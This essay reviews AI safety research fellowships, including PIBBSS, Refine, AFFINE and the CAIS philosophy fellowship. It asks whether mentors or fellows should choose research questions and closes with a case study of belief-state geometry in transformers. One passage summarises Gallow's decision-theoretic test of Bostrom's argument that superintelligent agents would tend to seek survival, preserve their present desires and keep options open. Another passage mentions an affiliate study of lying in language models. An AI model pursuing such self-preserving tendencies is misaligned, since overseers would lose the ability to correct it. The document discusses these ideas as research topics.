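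The breakdown also casts some doubt on how PIBBSS selected its first projects. The organisers had used a mentor's excitement as a rough sign that an analogy was worth pursuing. Mentors had been willing to give their time to the prosaic projects, yet by the end they were less excited about them than about the others. The organisers evidently could learn little from mentors' initial enthusiasm about how hard the translation would be. They might have learned more from a short trial in which a fellow spent the first two weeks writing down what corresponded to what.

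The organisers gave a success rate only for the three theoretical areas combined, so the difference between areas can only be estimated roughly. If by "momentum" they meant about the same as "interesting progress", five or six of the 11 fellows in those areas made progress. They estimated that 6 to 10 fellows made progress overall, which leaves between none and five of the other nine. If it was five, the other projects did slightly better than the theoretical ones. The organisers knew the projects well and clearly believed that theory had gone better, but their published figures are too imprecise to confirm it.

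Theoretical projects may also gain momentum more easily. A fellow who clarifies one concept usually finds others that need clarifying and can carry on, whereas one who predicts how a network will behave may discover within a fortnight that the prediction is wrong. If the organisers counted the conceptual work as progress and the failed prediction as a disappointment, their assessment would favour theory even if both fellows had learned the same amount.

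Prior machine learning experience may matter less now that AI agents can train a small network on request, but no published cohort results cover fellows who had such tools.

### The pull of an academic career

The PIBBSS organisers were fairly happy with the thinking that fellows did in 2022 but less happy with how much of it was written down. They named this as perhaps the main thing to improve and suspected that academic incentives were part of the cause. Fellows with obligations elsewhere might give the project less time. Their careers could also influence their choice of topic, how broadly they framed it and what kind of result they aimed for, sometimes without anyone saying so.

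The energy project could easily go wrong in this way. Suppose the ecologist will apply to ecology departments the following winter. A hiring committee would give her credit for testing whether the rainforest pattern holds in deserts and at sea, but probably none for a theory about the future of AI. She could in good faith spend all summer on the two ecological questions and leave the third, the only one her mentor cares about, to a paragraph at the end of the paper. Mentor direction gives only limited protection against this, because her mentor chose the question but she decides how to spend each day, and a fellow-led program would give even less protection.

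Academic incentives also sometimes led fellows to aim for papers where the organisers would have preferred forum posts. Alignment researchers discuss a lot of their work on public forums, so an idea posted there can get criticism within days, while a paper may take years to come out. For example, in its appeal for donations on Manifund, PIBBSS lists work on motivation in reinforcement learning that began in the 2022 fellowship and was published at CogSci, a cognitive science conference, in 2024.

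The wait is useful because conference acceptance is one of the few signs of quality that do not come from the organisers, and reviewers mostly have no stake in the fellowship. But reviewers judge the work by the standards of their own field. A cognitive scientist has no particular reason to ask whether a paper on learning makes AI safer, so acceptance is better evidence of sound research than of relevance.

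For 2023 the organisers planned to look more carefully at applicants' other commitments and to push fellows to release interim results. They also regretted attracting so few people from legal theory, political theory and institutional economics, though they had done better with philosophers, physicists and brain scientists.

### More structure and more experienced fellows

In the second year, Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić, PIBBSS's head of operations, tackled the shortage of written work partly by asking each of the 18 fellows for three project reports, at the start, middle and end (Nora and Dusan, 2024). The reports covered the project's goal, plan and progress, and how the result was supposed to reduce the risks from AI. Fellows also wrote a *pre-mortem*, in which they imagined that the project had failed and explained why. The reports and pre-mortems let the 11 mentors and the organisers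 see early on if a project was turning into a paper for another field.

All the fellows spent the second half of the program together at a six-week residency in Prague. At the end they presented their projects at a symposium that drew about 170 visitors. The organisers thought the reports had increased the amount and quality of what fellows produced, and were "considerably more excited" about the research than the year before. They also published a list of every fellow's project, and marked only one person as having submitted no written work. The list is much firmer evidence of output than the 2022 estimate, although it shows only that the fellows wrote something.

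Fellows in the second cohort also had, on average, about three years more research experience than those in the first, and a typical fellow was near the end of a doctorate or already a postdoc. After 2022 the organisers had concluded that inexperienced fellows had a harder time and needed more structure. The second cohort would probably have written more than the first even without the reports or the residency.

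Recruiting senior researchers is also in tension with the worry about academic incentives, because postdocs are often looking for their next academic job. The organisers did not say in the later public retrospectives whether this conflict had got worse. Perhaps experienced researchers finish papers faster, so the delay matters less. The shortage of social scientists continued. Most of the 2023 work concerned natural or biological systems, with exceptions such as a law professor's paper on liability for AI harms.

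In 2024 the program moved to London, where fellows worked for the full three months at LISA, an office used by many AI safety researchers. PIBBSS hired a dedicated program director, Clem von Stengel. It dropped the closing retreat to save money, a decision the organisers later regretted. The project list has 12 fellows, down from 18. The organisers reported that, compared with 2023, fellows were again more senior, more of their results were ready for publication, and more projects dealt with current machine-learning systems.

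In 2022 the organisers listed the tendency to aim for papers among the program's shortcomings, and by 2024 they counted publishable results among its successes. The two judgments are compatible, since a paper that is nearly ready in September doesn't delay researchers for long. But they make the cohorts hard to compare, because the organisers saw most of the first fellowship's value in what researchers had come to understand, and gave much more prominence to finished work in the third.

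It's also impossible to tell which changes helped, because between 2022 and 2024 PIBBSS changed the location, the time fellows spent together, the reporting, the staff and the seniority of the fellows. The cohort also shrank from 20 to 12, which could have improved the average result by itself if the organisers admitted only the strongest applicants or had more time for each fellow. The mentors' role also varied. One mentor in 2023 brought only a general enthusiasm for the overlap between neuroscience and interpretability, and the fellow turned it into several project ideas and picked one. That is close to a fellow-led project, but the organisers did not record how many others worked this way.

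### The dispute over drift

Ryan Kidd of MATS gave PIBBSS a grant in 2024, but the growing interest in present-day systems worried him. He valued the program for its basic research, some of which he thought was unlikely to pay off but might prove critical if alignment turned out harder than he expected. His main reservation in *Why I funded PIBBSS* was that the organisation might be turning towards "more mainstream AI interpretability", the study of what happens inside neural networks. He conceded that this could open up more funding, but he thought it would be a mistake because the field needed a home for "weird ideas" and PIBBSS was the most reputable place for them.

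Ammann, who had stepped down as PIBBSS's leader that June but remained on its board, replied at length. She still believed in basic research on intelligent behaviour from many perspectives, but after two years she "wasn't entirely happy with our concrete research outputs". This is much less enthusiastic than the 2023 retrospective she co-wrote, and the difference is a reason to discount the praise in such documents somewhat.

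She thought the problem was that researchers can't judge from theory alone what to work on next or whether they are making progress. She had seen many appealing theoretical ideas lead nowhere because nobody had to turn them into claims about a real system. She wanted theories that people could use to build or change something and reliably get the intended result. She thought a project with no connection to experiment could still be worth supporting, but that finding such a connection would be a large part of making progress.

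The ecologist's own question looks better than her mentor's by this standard. She can disturb a network during training, measure how quickly it recovers, and see whether slow recovery precedes a sudden change. The energy project has no comparable test because it concerns a world full of AI systems, which does not exist yet. Ammann's argument therefore does not favour mentor direction in itself, since a fellow who chose a question alone can use experiments to find some of the mistakes a mentor would otherwise have to correct.

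Ammann wanted roughly 10% to 15% of a fellowship cohort to be empirical machine-learning people or projects, partly because she thought they improved the group. Above 20%, she would start to worry that PIBBSS was losing something essential, especially since MATS already served that kind of researcher.

Lucas Teixeira, the research director, called the changes updates to the founding vision rather than a departure from it. PIBBSS began with the idea that researchers could study brains and ecosystems as stand-ins for future AI systems, which nobody can examine yet. Teixeira added today's neural networks as another stand-in. They are arguably closer to future systems, but researchers who forget that they are still only stand-ins will make mistakes. Teixeira preferred quick experiments on current models to the older route from philosophy to mathematics to engineering, but did not want to limit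 the fellowship to that approach, because its purpose is to serve the field. Teixeira thought it was especially worth hosting other kinds of research after MIRI, an institute long associated with theoretical alignment work, had recently changed direction.

A recent mentor who worked on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network, thought Kidd's word "mainstream" was misleading because it implied that MATS could do the same research just as well. The mentor thought that PIBBSS would admit people whom MATS might reject, and that interpretability needed new perspectives as much as any other area. This mentor wanted 10% to 20% of fellows to do empirical work, half of them in interpretability, and had seen at the PIBBSS retreat how much theorists and experimenters gained from talking to each other.

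PIBBSS made a similar case to donors in its Manifund appeal, saying that it wanted to produce new research leaders with new ideas rather than speed up agendas that already had leaders. It shared the theorists' belief in conceptual innovation and the experimenters' liking for quick feedback, but complained that interpretability researchers do too little to test whether their explanations are wrong. It also said that it pairs senior theorists with experienced machine-learning engineers, which, if it works, directly addresses the gap that held back prosaic projects in 2022. Nešić, in *Dušan D. Nešić (Dushan)*, a page of his forum comments, describes the organisation as "mostly focused in non-prosaic directions" and passes on one mentor's view that alignment needs more philosophers rather than more prosaic researchers. Anyone raising money for PIBBSS had a reason to stress its distinctiveness,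 so the project lists are a better guide.

In 2022, two of the 20 fellows worked on experimental and applied projects. Judging by the short descriptions that Nora and Dusan published, about five of the 18 fellows in 2023 studied language models directly. About five of the 12 fellows PIBBSS listed in 2024 did so. If all of these projects count as empirical machine learning, the 2024 share was around 40%, twice the level at which Ammann said she would begin to worry. She may have had a narrower category in mind, such as fellows who came from machine learning.

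Kidd's more specific fear about interpretability has less support. Only one of the 2024 projects was clearly mainstream interpretability work. It examined sparse autoencoders, a standard tool for breaking down a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret, and was done by a fellow from biomedical research. Other projects used language models to study cultural evolution, or applied ideas from computational neuroscience to how models learn from a prompt. The projects had moved towards current AI, but many of their questions still came from the fellows' home fields. Fellows had found roughly this combination hardest in 2022, when few of them knew enough machine learning to do it.

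Even so, the organisers seem to have accepted part of the criticism. In their plans after the 2024 cohort, they promised to "better balance research direction diversity", which they called the program's usual strength.

Results on a familiar topic are easier to judge. One mentor in 2024 described a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", or better than about 70% of papers in mechanistic interpretability. The estimate is rough and comes from someone involved in the project, but it compares the work with research outside the program. A paper that starts a new area can't be ranked this way because the area has no other papers yet. A program under pressure to show results may therefore drift towards established topics, even if everyone involved would prefer strange ones.

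Another reader in the same discussion doubted that unusual theory would be much use as insurance. They argued that the leading approaches to alignment depend on AI improving gradually, which makes the problem far easier. Companies would probably keep using those approaches even if a good method existed for a sudden jump in ability. The theory would matter only if it also worked better than the easier methods in the gradual case, or if strong evidence of an approaching jump persuaded companies to switch. On this view, the indirect effect on safety is a more serious weakness of the 2022 theory projects than the organisers allowed, because even a correct theory would help only if somebody had a reason to adopt it.

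Von Stengel, who had just led the 2024 fellowship, was more optimistic about basic research and thought it would also inform work on current systems. But von Stengel strongly agreed with another of Kidd's requests, that PIBBSS publish how it selects applicants and sets research priorities, and said the organisation did not do this very well. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the topics changed because fellows wanted to study language models, because the available mentors did, or because the organisers admitted different people.

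### The cohorts since 2024

PIBBSS does not appear to have published a retrospective on its 2025 or 2026 cohorts. PIBBSS (2026) reports more than 73 alumni, only about 50 of them from the first three cohorts. The public evidence on the later fellows is mainly calls for applications.

After the 2024 cohort, the PIBBSS organisers said they would explore funding tied to specific research directions. In January 2025, PIBBSS added a track for research on cooperation in AI systems, which may be an example. A track like this narrows the choice of question before a mentor or fellow proposes one, so a program can direct research without giving its mentors more control.

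The fellowship still recruits from many disciplines. For summer 2026, PrincInt invited researchers from fields such as neuroscience, economics and political theory to work with AI safety mentors, and the call for the winter cohort adds ecology, linguistics and media studies. PrincInt has also advertised two-year postdoctoral positions in Toronto, jointly with the Fields Institute, on the mathematical foundations of interpretability. Some of the interpretability work that Kidd expected has therefore gone into a separate program for mathematicians, where it need not displace the fellowship's stranger projects. It is impossible to tell from the calls whether fellows have kept choosing such projects.

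## Organisers' reports from programs without topic-setting mentors

No alignment researcher gave participants a question to work on at Refine, AFFINE or a Center for AI Safety fellowship for philosophers. PIBBSS has also let some of its researchers work without a mentor. The organisers were again judging their own programs, but Adam Shimi at least announced a target for Refine and then published a score against it.

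### Refine's score of 0 out of 5

Refine ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then at Conjecture's office in London. Shimi wanted participants to create their own research agendas, radically different from existing ones. A few weeks after the program ended, he wrote in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* that none of the five participants had met this goal. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an agenda, and another had found a neglected opportunity to help the field grow. The fifth felt they needed to learn more before working directly on alignment.

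Shimi was happy with much of the rest. Participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers discuss their work, and he thought they had all become more productive. Several established researchers told him that the participants now understood the alignment problem deeply. Others were more critical, but he gave extra weight to the praise because he considered the field generally negative. He acknowledged that some participants had worked in alignment before, so not all of their knowledge came from Refine.

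The score is weak evidence against research freedom. Even if a program like this turned one participant in five into the founder of a new agenda, which would be a remarkable rate, a cohort of five would produce none about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Shimi also measured very early, if Ryan Kidd of MATS is right that this kind of researcher needs 12 to 24 months of training. The score also has no baseline, since Shimi knew of no similar statistics from MATS or anyone else when a reader asked. Zero may be normal for every program in the field.

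One participant's later work also complicates the result. In its appeal for donations, PIBBSS credits Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of the five, with originating the developmental interpretability agenda by scouting the mathematician Daniel Murfet. The agenda studies how structure forms inside a network during training, which is close to the ecologist's lake question. Gietelink Oldenziel might have done this without Refine, and PIBBSS was praising a member of its own board. But if the credit is fair, a Refine participant helped start a new agenda by bringing in an outside expert.

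### Why Shimi thought it missed

Shimi first blamed his advertising. He had looked for applicants on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two communities that had been discussing risks from AI for years. He wrote that there was no way he would end up with a linguist or a sociologist. The cohort varied in nationality, with four people from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. But according to Conjecture, two of the five already had deep ties to the alignment field, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and only one was relatively new to it.

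He also thought he should have selected harder for people who were eager to start conceptual work at once, could tolerate the emotional and financial strain of independent research, had ideas of their own, and could make mistakes and learn from them. Most participants did well on these four traits overall, but each of them needed to improve on at least one. Stricter selection might have produced more independent researchers. It's less clear that it would have produced more unusual ideas, since an applicant could have all four traits and still think about alignment much as everyone else does.

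His third explanation was that participants didn't understand the problem well enough early on. Apart from giving feedback on their work, he had mostly discussed two ideas about why alignment is hard and which hidden assumptions to watch for. In hindsight, he would have had participants attack existing models of the problem from the start, explain how their own work was supposed to help, and survey current research broadly. He thought this would have made his feedback much more effective, because he would have spent less effort translating their ideas into something relevant to alignment.

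This was a considerable change of mind. Before the program, Shimi had listed the belief that newcomers must know all the previous literature as one of the field's misconceptions, and he had wanted to protect them from inherited assumptions. A tour of many approaches is still quite different from an apprenticeship in one, but participants would learn how the field divides up the problem before they had time to find their own way of doing so. Refine had already taken a step in that direction with a reading group before the program, which covered posts by five established researchers. Two of them, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, had also agreed to assess participants' work at the end.

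Refine is therefore weak evidence about how domain experts would use their freedom. The ecologist would probably never have seen the advertisement. Participants had mostly picked up the field's way of thinking before their ten weeks of free choice began, and if Shimi was right about how strongly early influences shape researchers, it had shaped some of them before he met them. Still, the result suggests that removing the topic-setting mentor alone is not enough to produce radically new agendas. An organiser who wants those may also have to recruit people who have spent years thinking about other subjects.

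By November 2022 Shimi also doubted the goal of creating new researchers and new directions. He argued that it leaves the next generation to answer the hard question of what has to be done to solve alignment. He thought this could make sense if there were plenty of time, or for someone with no ideas about the question. But he led a team at Conjecture that was working on it, and he considered himself worse at running programs than almost any other organiser he knew.

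Changing a target after missing it usually deserves some suspicion, but here it doesn't make Refine look any better, because if the target was wrong, hitting it would have been worth less too. Conjecture planned no second cohort. Shimi thought MATS could take over some of what he had been trying to do, and he had already shared his ideas about productive mistakes with its organisers. The main thing he did not expect MATS to cover was recruiting people with very different backgrounds, which he thought PIBBSS might manage.

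### A month without required output

Thirty people attended the first AFFINE seminar in 2026. They spent a month on the foundations of aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and the organisers did not require them to produce anything.

AFFINE's organisers give a reason for this that also applies to mentored programs. They think alignment researchers still lack the concepts to state their central problem properly. Funders and employers reward results that others can easily recognise, and most training programs want such results within months. A newcomer can meet that demand only by working within an existing framing of the problem. On this view, a deadline can direct research as much as a mentor can. Refine's participants had no assigned topics, but they had three months, many posts to write and five established researchers waiting to read the results.

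The organisers wanted participants to learn mainly from each other. They thought there were too few good mentors, and that following a single mentor discourages the initiative they wanted. Participants used an app to mark topics they were willing to explain, and others could book a session with them. The organisers valued these sessions partly for their benefit to the person explaining, who has to reorganise what they know to teach it.

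AFFINE's organisers credit 19 mentors, among them Vanessa Kosoy, Jan Kulveit and Linda Linsefors, who had been a participant in Refine. That is about as many mentors per participant as PIBBSS had in 2023, but AFFINE did not assign participants to particular mentors. The mentors gave talks, workshops and individual advice, some of them for only part of the month.

AFFINE's organisers had trouble convincing participants that nobody was judging their output. Participants tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted so they could do well at it. The organisers eventually solved the problem, in their view, by telling participants outright that they were there for ambitious, holistic theory, and not for anything empirical or anything they could make significant headway on in a month. Shimi had worried about something similar at Refine. He thought constant evaluation was corrosive, so he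 planned to evaluate people only during selection and after the program.

That instruction restricted the choice of topic quite severely. It would have ruled out the ecologist's lake project, because the project is an experiment and she could hope to make progress on it within a month. Her mentor's energy project might have been allowed, as long as she didn't spend much time on the desert data. Participants could choose their own questions, but the organisers had already decided that these would be theoretical. Participants who were still anxious to please could also tell from the instruction what kind of topic the organisers wanted.

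AFFINE's organisers admit that they can't measure whether participants thought more freely. They point to how many whiteboards participants filled instead of reading or writing papers, and they report very favourable survey ratings while playing down the importance of numbers. Their account is partly an appeal for new mentors and staff, but they also admit to many mistakes, which are more informative than the praise. For the next seminar, they plan a clearer statement of purpose and a curriculum that begins with the hard problems and the weaknesses of existing models. After that, they want participants to have more unscheduled time and a mentor each for open-ended guidance.

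Shimi had reached much the same conclusion about early teaching four years before. This is the most useful point of agreement between the two programs, because both sets of organisers had hoped that capable people with time and freedom would find the core of the problem on their own. Both wanted to teach the problem first and then let participants choose their own questions, rather than assign them.

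Some AFFINE participants worked in governance or public communication, or wanted to, and the organisers at first thought this was a flaw in a theory seminar. These participants later told them that AFFINE had been much more useful than governance events they had attended, and AFFINE now wants to recruit people like them deliberately. Their comments concern what they learned rather than any research they did.

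### Finding questions while AI answers them

Another of AFFINE's reasons for training people to find questions is that AI is taking over much of the work of answering them. Current models are very good at scientific problems that can be stated precisely and checked reliably, such as those in coding and technical mathematics. The organisers quote the alignment theorist Abram Demski, who found that Claude 4.8 made it possible to "just keep going" and keep making progress. They found Anthropic's Fable model to be another large improvement for mathematical research.

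They expect AI companies to hand over much of alignment research to such systems, and they foresee two difficulties even if the systems are trustworthy: people find it hard to evaluate intellectual work they could not do themselves, and the systems will be weakest where nobody has worked out how to pose the problem. Progress would then depend on people who understand the problem well enough to ask the right questions, so a program should train that skill rather than the ability to carry out well-specified projects.

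The organisers are forecasting that this skill will be decisive, and they support the forecast mainly with impressions of how much recent models have improved. Most of the technical organisations in Teichman's interviews similarly predicted that Connectors would become more valuable. But AI systems might also be poor at the invention needed to answer a question once somebody has posed it, and then people would still need practice at answering questions as well as finding them.

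Even if AFFINE's forecast is right, fellows might learn faster how to find good questions by watching an experienced researcher reject nine questions and keep one than by choosing alone.

### A fellowship for philosophers

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, ran a much longer program for people from a single field, philosophy. Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks (2022) wrote in *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* that it would run from January to August 2023 and give each philosopher a $60,000 grant and money for housing. About a dozen came. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a grant of $1,433,000 to CAIS, mainly for this fellowship.

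CAIS asked its fellows to find something conceptually unclear in the AI safety literature, analyse it using philosophy, and publish the result to inform research and strategy. PIBBSS's first fellowship also applied fellows' knowledge of other fields to alignment problems, but there an alignment researcher supplied the problem.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* names 13 guest speakers, nine of them philosophers or ethicists and four AI researchers, but no mentors paired with fellows. In the comments on *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*, a philosopher asked whether fellows would have any time for their own research agendas. Oliver Zhang replied that they could pursue an existing agenda as part of the fellowship if it matched the kind of work CAIS was excited about, and otherwise only in their free time. CAIS therefore decided what counted as fellowship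 research, but within those limits the fellows seem to have chosen their own topics, since these are varied and often follow their earlier interests.

Cameron Kirk-Giannini, for example, told Rutgers, his university, that he had been thinking since graduate school about whether machines could have minds and what people would owe them if they did. During the fellowship he worked on the wellbeing of AI systems, conflict between future AI systems, and the safety of AI agents, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Cameron Kirk-Giannini*. He wrote several papers with another fellow, Simon Goldstein, who had moved further from his earlier research. Goldstein's main research area before he turned to AI was philosophical logic, according to Forethought's *Simon Goldstein*.

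J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* is a good example of what CAIS was asking for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as survival, resources and better technology, and that this makes catastrophe the likely default result of building a superintelligence. Gallow tests this argument with decision theory. He represents the desires of a superintelligent agent, Sia, by a function that assigns higher numbers to possible worlds that satisfy her better. He then supposes that her desires are drawn at random from all such functions, and asks which acts she would tend to choose if she were rational. If Sia has *n* options and the chance that she chooses a particular one is greater than 1/*n*, then rationality favours that option to some degree, whatever she wants.

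Gallow finds three such tendencies. Sia leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more options later. He finds no similar tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the argument at best weakly supports the prediction of catastrophe. An alignment researcher could object that training does not pick an AI's desires at random. Gallow calls a version of this worry fair but sets it aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms.

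Gallow's conclusion can't have been especially convenient for CAIS, which published a widely reported statement on the risk of extinction from AI in the same year. This suggests that CAIS influenced which topics the fellows chose but not what they concluded. Gallow thanks the other fellows and Dan Hendrycks, CAIS's founder, for their feedback, so the fellows evidently got detailed criticism without individual mentors. Halfway through the fellowship, they also posted their drafts publicly for comment in *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*.

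CAIS at first counted 18 papers by the fellows, on subjects such as interpretability, corrigibility and worlds with several powerful AI systems. The count had risen to 21 by the end of the year (Center for AI Safety, 2023), and CAIS now puts it at more than 25. The first draft it lists, by Elliott Thornley, came out on 20 February, within two months of the program's start. Fellows also received $50,000 to run a workshop for technical and conceptual researchers.

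*Philosophical Studies*, a well-known philosophy journal, agreed to a special issue on AI safety, which drew more than 30 submissions. A dozen fellows probably did not write most of them, so the program seems to have interested philosophers whom CAIS was not paying. One accepted fellowship paper, William D'Alessandro's *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that giving AI systems moral rules might do less for safety than people assume. Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks edited the issue, so acceptance there is less independent than usual. Jacqueline Harding's paper in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* and Nathaniel Sharadin's in *Inquiry* are better evidence of quality.

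This is the best evidence from any of these programs that experts from another field can choose good questions with little direction, but the conditions were favourable. The fellows had about seven months, more than twice as long as a PIBBSS fellowship, and many were established academics. Philosophers can also start on agency or rational choice without learning to train a neural network, and PIBBSS had found in 2022 that this kind of theoretical project went relatively well. The ecologist would have needed much more help. The number of papers is also weak evidence of relevance, because CAIS wanted the fellows to guide technical research and the count doesn't measure whether any technical researcher took their advice.

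The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had said it would be excited to repeat the philosophers' fellowship if things went well, but it now lists the fellowship as a past project. In the summer of 2026 it instead ran a three-month AI and Society Fellowship for economists, lawyers and scholars of international relations, which it describes as building on the philosophers' success. CAIS says fellows will define their own research directions and work with "significant autonomy". Applicants must submit a short proposal, and CAIS favours research that can produce something within three to six months. AFFINE's organisers would say that this time frame limits fellows' choice of research more than the word "autonomy" suggests. It also helps keep fellows from spending the whole summer looking for a question.

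### PIBBSS without mentors

A handful of PIBBSS fellows worked without a mentor in 2023. They might have offered a direct comparison with the fellows who had one, because both groups were in the same program, got the same support from the organisers and wrote the same reports. Nora and Dusan judged afterwards that the arrangement "essentially worked well" and could partly relieve the shortage of mentors.

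The organisers' project list does not show which fellows had no mentor, so outsiders cannot compare their work with that of the other fellows. Most of the 11 mentors took one fellow and some took two, so if each mentored fellow had one mentor, between two and five of the 18 fellows had none.

Even with a full list, the comparison would favour the fellows without mentors, because they had to clear what the organisers called a "fairly high bar" before they could work alone. If they did better than the others, it would be unclear whether the freedom had helped them or whether they would have done well with any mentor. Some mentored fellows also needed little mentoring. One mentor said that a project had gone about as well as it possibly could, with hardly any guidance, and that the fellow had sent pages of mathematical and philosophical ideas every week. The 2023 cohort does show that organisers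 can offer freedom to a few people they trust without redesigning the program for everyone.

In January 2024, PIBBSS announced an affiliate program, a longer arrangement for more experienced researchers. Affiliates work on their own lines of research, and PIBBSS covers their salaries and expenses. Most public information about the program comes from PIBBSS's funding request, which was written to persuade donors. PIBBSS was then supporting six affiliates and estimated that each cost about $50,000 for six months, compared with $30,000 for a fellow for three months.

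PIBBSS pairs these researchers with machine-learning engineers, who help them run experiments and teach them to write reusable code and get reproducible results. PIBBSS says this made the experimental side of neuroscientist Adam Shai's work significantly better and faster. Lucas Teixeira, the research director who helped with that work, had earlier helped run Refine, where participants got criticism of their ideas but no comparable engineering support.

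An engineer of this kind can help a researcher without choosing the question. The ecologist could keep her lake project and work with someone who can save copies of a network during training and spot a broken experiment. If she had only a mentor with strong views on the future of AI, she might get a better question but still be unable to run the test.

PIBBSS still influences what affiliates work on. It says it is betting on a "focused inside view", meaning its own judgment of which research is promising, and it hired three researchers for a summer to help set the program's technical priorities and look for suitable people. It also says it can quickly correct newcomers' misguided ideas. PIBBSS gives a lot of freedom to academics whose work fits its priorities, but it may never make others an offer.

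The request for funding lists several successes and no failures. Two researchers began and finished a study of lying in language models during their time in the first group of affiliates, and it was accepted to a workshop at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. PIBBSS also quotes Fernando Rosas, an expert on complex systems with more than 125 published articles, who had seen no way into the field until he attended a PIBBSS retreat. These are good signs about recruitment and at least one piece of research, but an organisation that makes several risky bets will usually have some that disappoint.

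Ryan Kidd, who runs a program that could be seen as a competitor to PIBBSS, thought that PIBBSS had a decent record of recruiting experienced academics and helping them apply their skills to AI safety. But he said he did not really know how to evaluate such speculative research and would rather defer to experts, and he suggested that PIBBSS could provide that expertise. His support is therefore better evidence of his trust in the organisation than of the quality of the affiliates' results.

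### The same work by different standards

The programs selected different people and wanted different things from them, so their verdicts can't be set against each other directly.

| Program | Selection | Feedback | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refine, 2022 | Five people, mostly familiar with alignment | Shimi throughout; established researchers at the end | A radically different research agenda |
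| AFFINE, 2026 | Thirty people, mostly with scientific or technical training | Other participants; mentors on request | Freer thinking about the whole problem |
| CAIS Philosophy Fellowship, 2023 | About a dozen academic philosophers | Other fellows, CAIS and forum readers | Conceptual research that informs the field, counted mostly in papers |
| PIBBSS fellows without mentors, 2023 | A handful who met a higher bar | Organisers and other fellows | Organisers' overall judgment |
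| PIBBSS affiliates, from 2024 | Researchers from mid-doctorate to professor | PIBBSS's research staff and engineers | New lines of research and people to lead them |

Refine looks like the failure among these programs largely because Shimi chose the hardest standard and applied it strictly. Shimi would probably not have counted Gallow's paper as a success. It is careful and original, but it examines a thesis that alignment researchers had been discussing for years, and Shimi wanted people to leave such theses behind. If Refine had counted written work, as CAIS did, it could have reported five posts per participant in three months. AFFINE's organisers might have seen either the paper or the posts as a sign that somebody had settled on a question too early.

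Selection probably explains much of the remaining difference. CAIS and the affiliate program chose people who had already shown, usually over years of academic work, that they could find a question and finish a project. PIBBSS looked for the same evidence in 2023 before it let anyone work alone. Refine looked for resourcefulness and unusual ideas, which are harder to judge from an application. An organiser who gave fellows as much freedom as CAIS gave its philosophers, but recruited as Refine did, would have little reason to expect CAIS's results.

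Feedback varied less than the absence of mentors might suggest. Everyone had somebody knowledgeable to talk to, and each program's organisers had some say over which kinds of work were welcome. None of these programs left a newcomer alone with a question for three months, so their results can't be used to predict how the ecologist would manage with only a stipend and a desk.

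## Case histories of imported research questions

Organisers usually describe a fellow's project in a sentence or two, too briefly to show where its question came from, but the origins of some questions can be found in papers and interviews. Adam Shai and Paul Riechers used a branch of physics to study neural networks. Gabriel Weil drew on accident law, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley drew on decision theory. Nischal Mainali tried methods from neuroscience, and Matthew Lutz started from research on army ants. Matthew Clarke left biomedical research for a topic that alignment researchers were already studying.

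### Computational mechanics and neural networks

Computational mechanics grew out of chaos theory. Physicists wanted to know how well anyone could predict a complicated process, and what a predictor would have to remember about its past. Riechers had a doctorate in the subject. Shai, a neuroscientist who trained rats on simple tasks, had come across the theory years earlier and talked about it to his lab mates.

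*Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (Filan, 2024) describes how Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a former Refine participant, unexpectedly contacted Riechers to suggest that computational mechanics could help with AI safety. Neither Riechers nor Shai thought it would, and Riechers told him he sounded like a crazy person. Both objected that computational mechanics is about systems that change over time, whereas a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) passes information in one direction, from its first layer to its last. Riechers changed his mind when he realised that a transformer's predictions do change over time in one sense, because it updates them with each new piece of text it reads.

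*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the theory with a simple machine that prints a 0, then a 1, then either digit with equal probability, and repeats. Someone who knows the rule but starts reading at an arbitrary point has to work out where the machine is in its cycle. At first, each of the three positions has a probability of 1/3.

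Suppose the reader sees a 1. Either the machine printed its fixed 1 (probability 1/3), or it printed the random digit and that came up as 1 (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the reader now assigns a 2/3 chance to the random digit coming next and a 1/3 chance to the fixed 0. A second 1 would make the reader certain of the machine's position, because two 1s in a row can only be the fixed 1 followed by the random digit.

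The reader's three probabilities make up a *belief state*. Since they add up to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one position. The *belief-state geometry* is the pattern formed by all the points the reader could reach.

Two different belief states can give the same forecast for the next digit. A reader who has seen only 01 knows that the random digit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. A reader who has seen only 10 can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next, so the odds are the same. But the digit after next is certain to be 0 after 01, and has only a 1/4 chance of being 0 after 10. An ideal predictor therefore has to distinguish the two situations, even if its only task is to guess one digit at a time.

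Developers train language models to guess the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Shai, Riechers and their co-authors therefore predicted that a trained network would contain the belief-state geometry of the process that produced its training data. They trained a small transformer on the output of Mess3, a process with three hidden states and a three-letter alphabet. The belief states of Mess3 form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

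The researchers recorded the network's internal activity as 64 numbers for each position in the text. They used linear regression to find the two-dimensional slice of that activity that best matched the belief states. The fractal appeared in this slice, although the network had been trained only on strings of letters. It emerged gradually during training and was still visible when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the middle of the triangle, so the regression was not simply forcing the data into the expected shape.

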